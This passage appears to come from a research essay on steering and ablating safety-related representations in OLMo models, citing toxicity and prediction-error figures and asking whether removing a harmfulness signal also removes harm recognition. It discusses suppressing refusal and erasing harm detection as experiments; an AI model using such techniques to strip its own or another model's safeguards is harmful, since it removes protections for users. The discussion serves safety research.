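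Li and colleagues' steering results with Olmo-1B fit this idea. They steered the models to produce less toxic text and measured how much this increased prediction error on ordinary web pages. For the model trained without 4chan text, strong steering cut the toxicity score from 41.40 to 19.82 and raised the error from 2.60 to 2.88. For the model trained with 10% 4chan text, weak steering cut the score from 49.50 to 16.25 and raised the error only from 2.62 to 2.65. Training on some toxic text therefore let steering reduce toxicity further with a smaller increase in error. However, Li and colleagues didn't report whether the steered models could still identify toxic text.

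Suppressing refusal had a small effect on OLMo's moral judgement, but that experiment left harm recognition in place, so it doesn't settle whether recognising harm requires general world knowledge either. A direct test would remove the harmfulness signal, check that no other copies remained, and then measure the model's general ability.

Even after its harmfulness signal is successfully removed, a model might recognise harm through a written chain of reasoning. It could still know that bleach and ammonia give off a gas, that the gas injures people and that the bathroom is closed. If asked what would happen, it could reason from these facts to the conclusion that the plan is dangerous. Preventing that conclusion would mean damaging the facts or the reasoning, so the claim about removal is most plausible here. But the claim then concerns the ability to work out harm when prompted, and a model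 can have that ability without representing the danger when it first reads the request.
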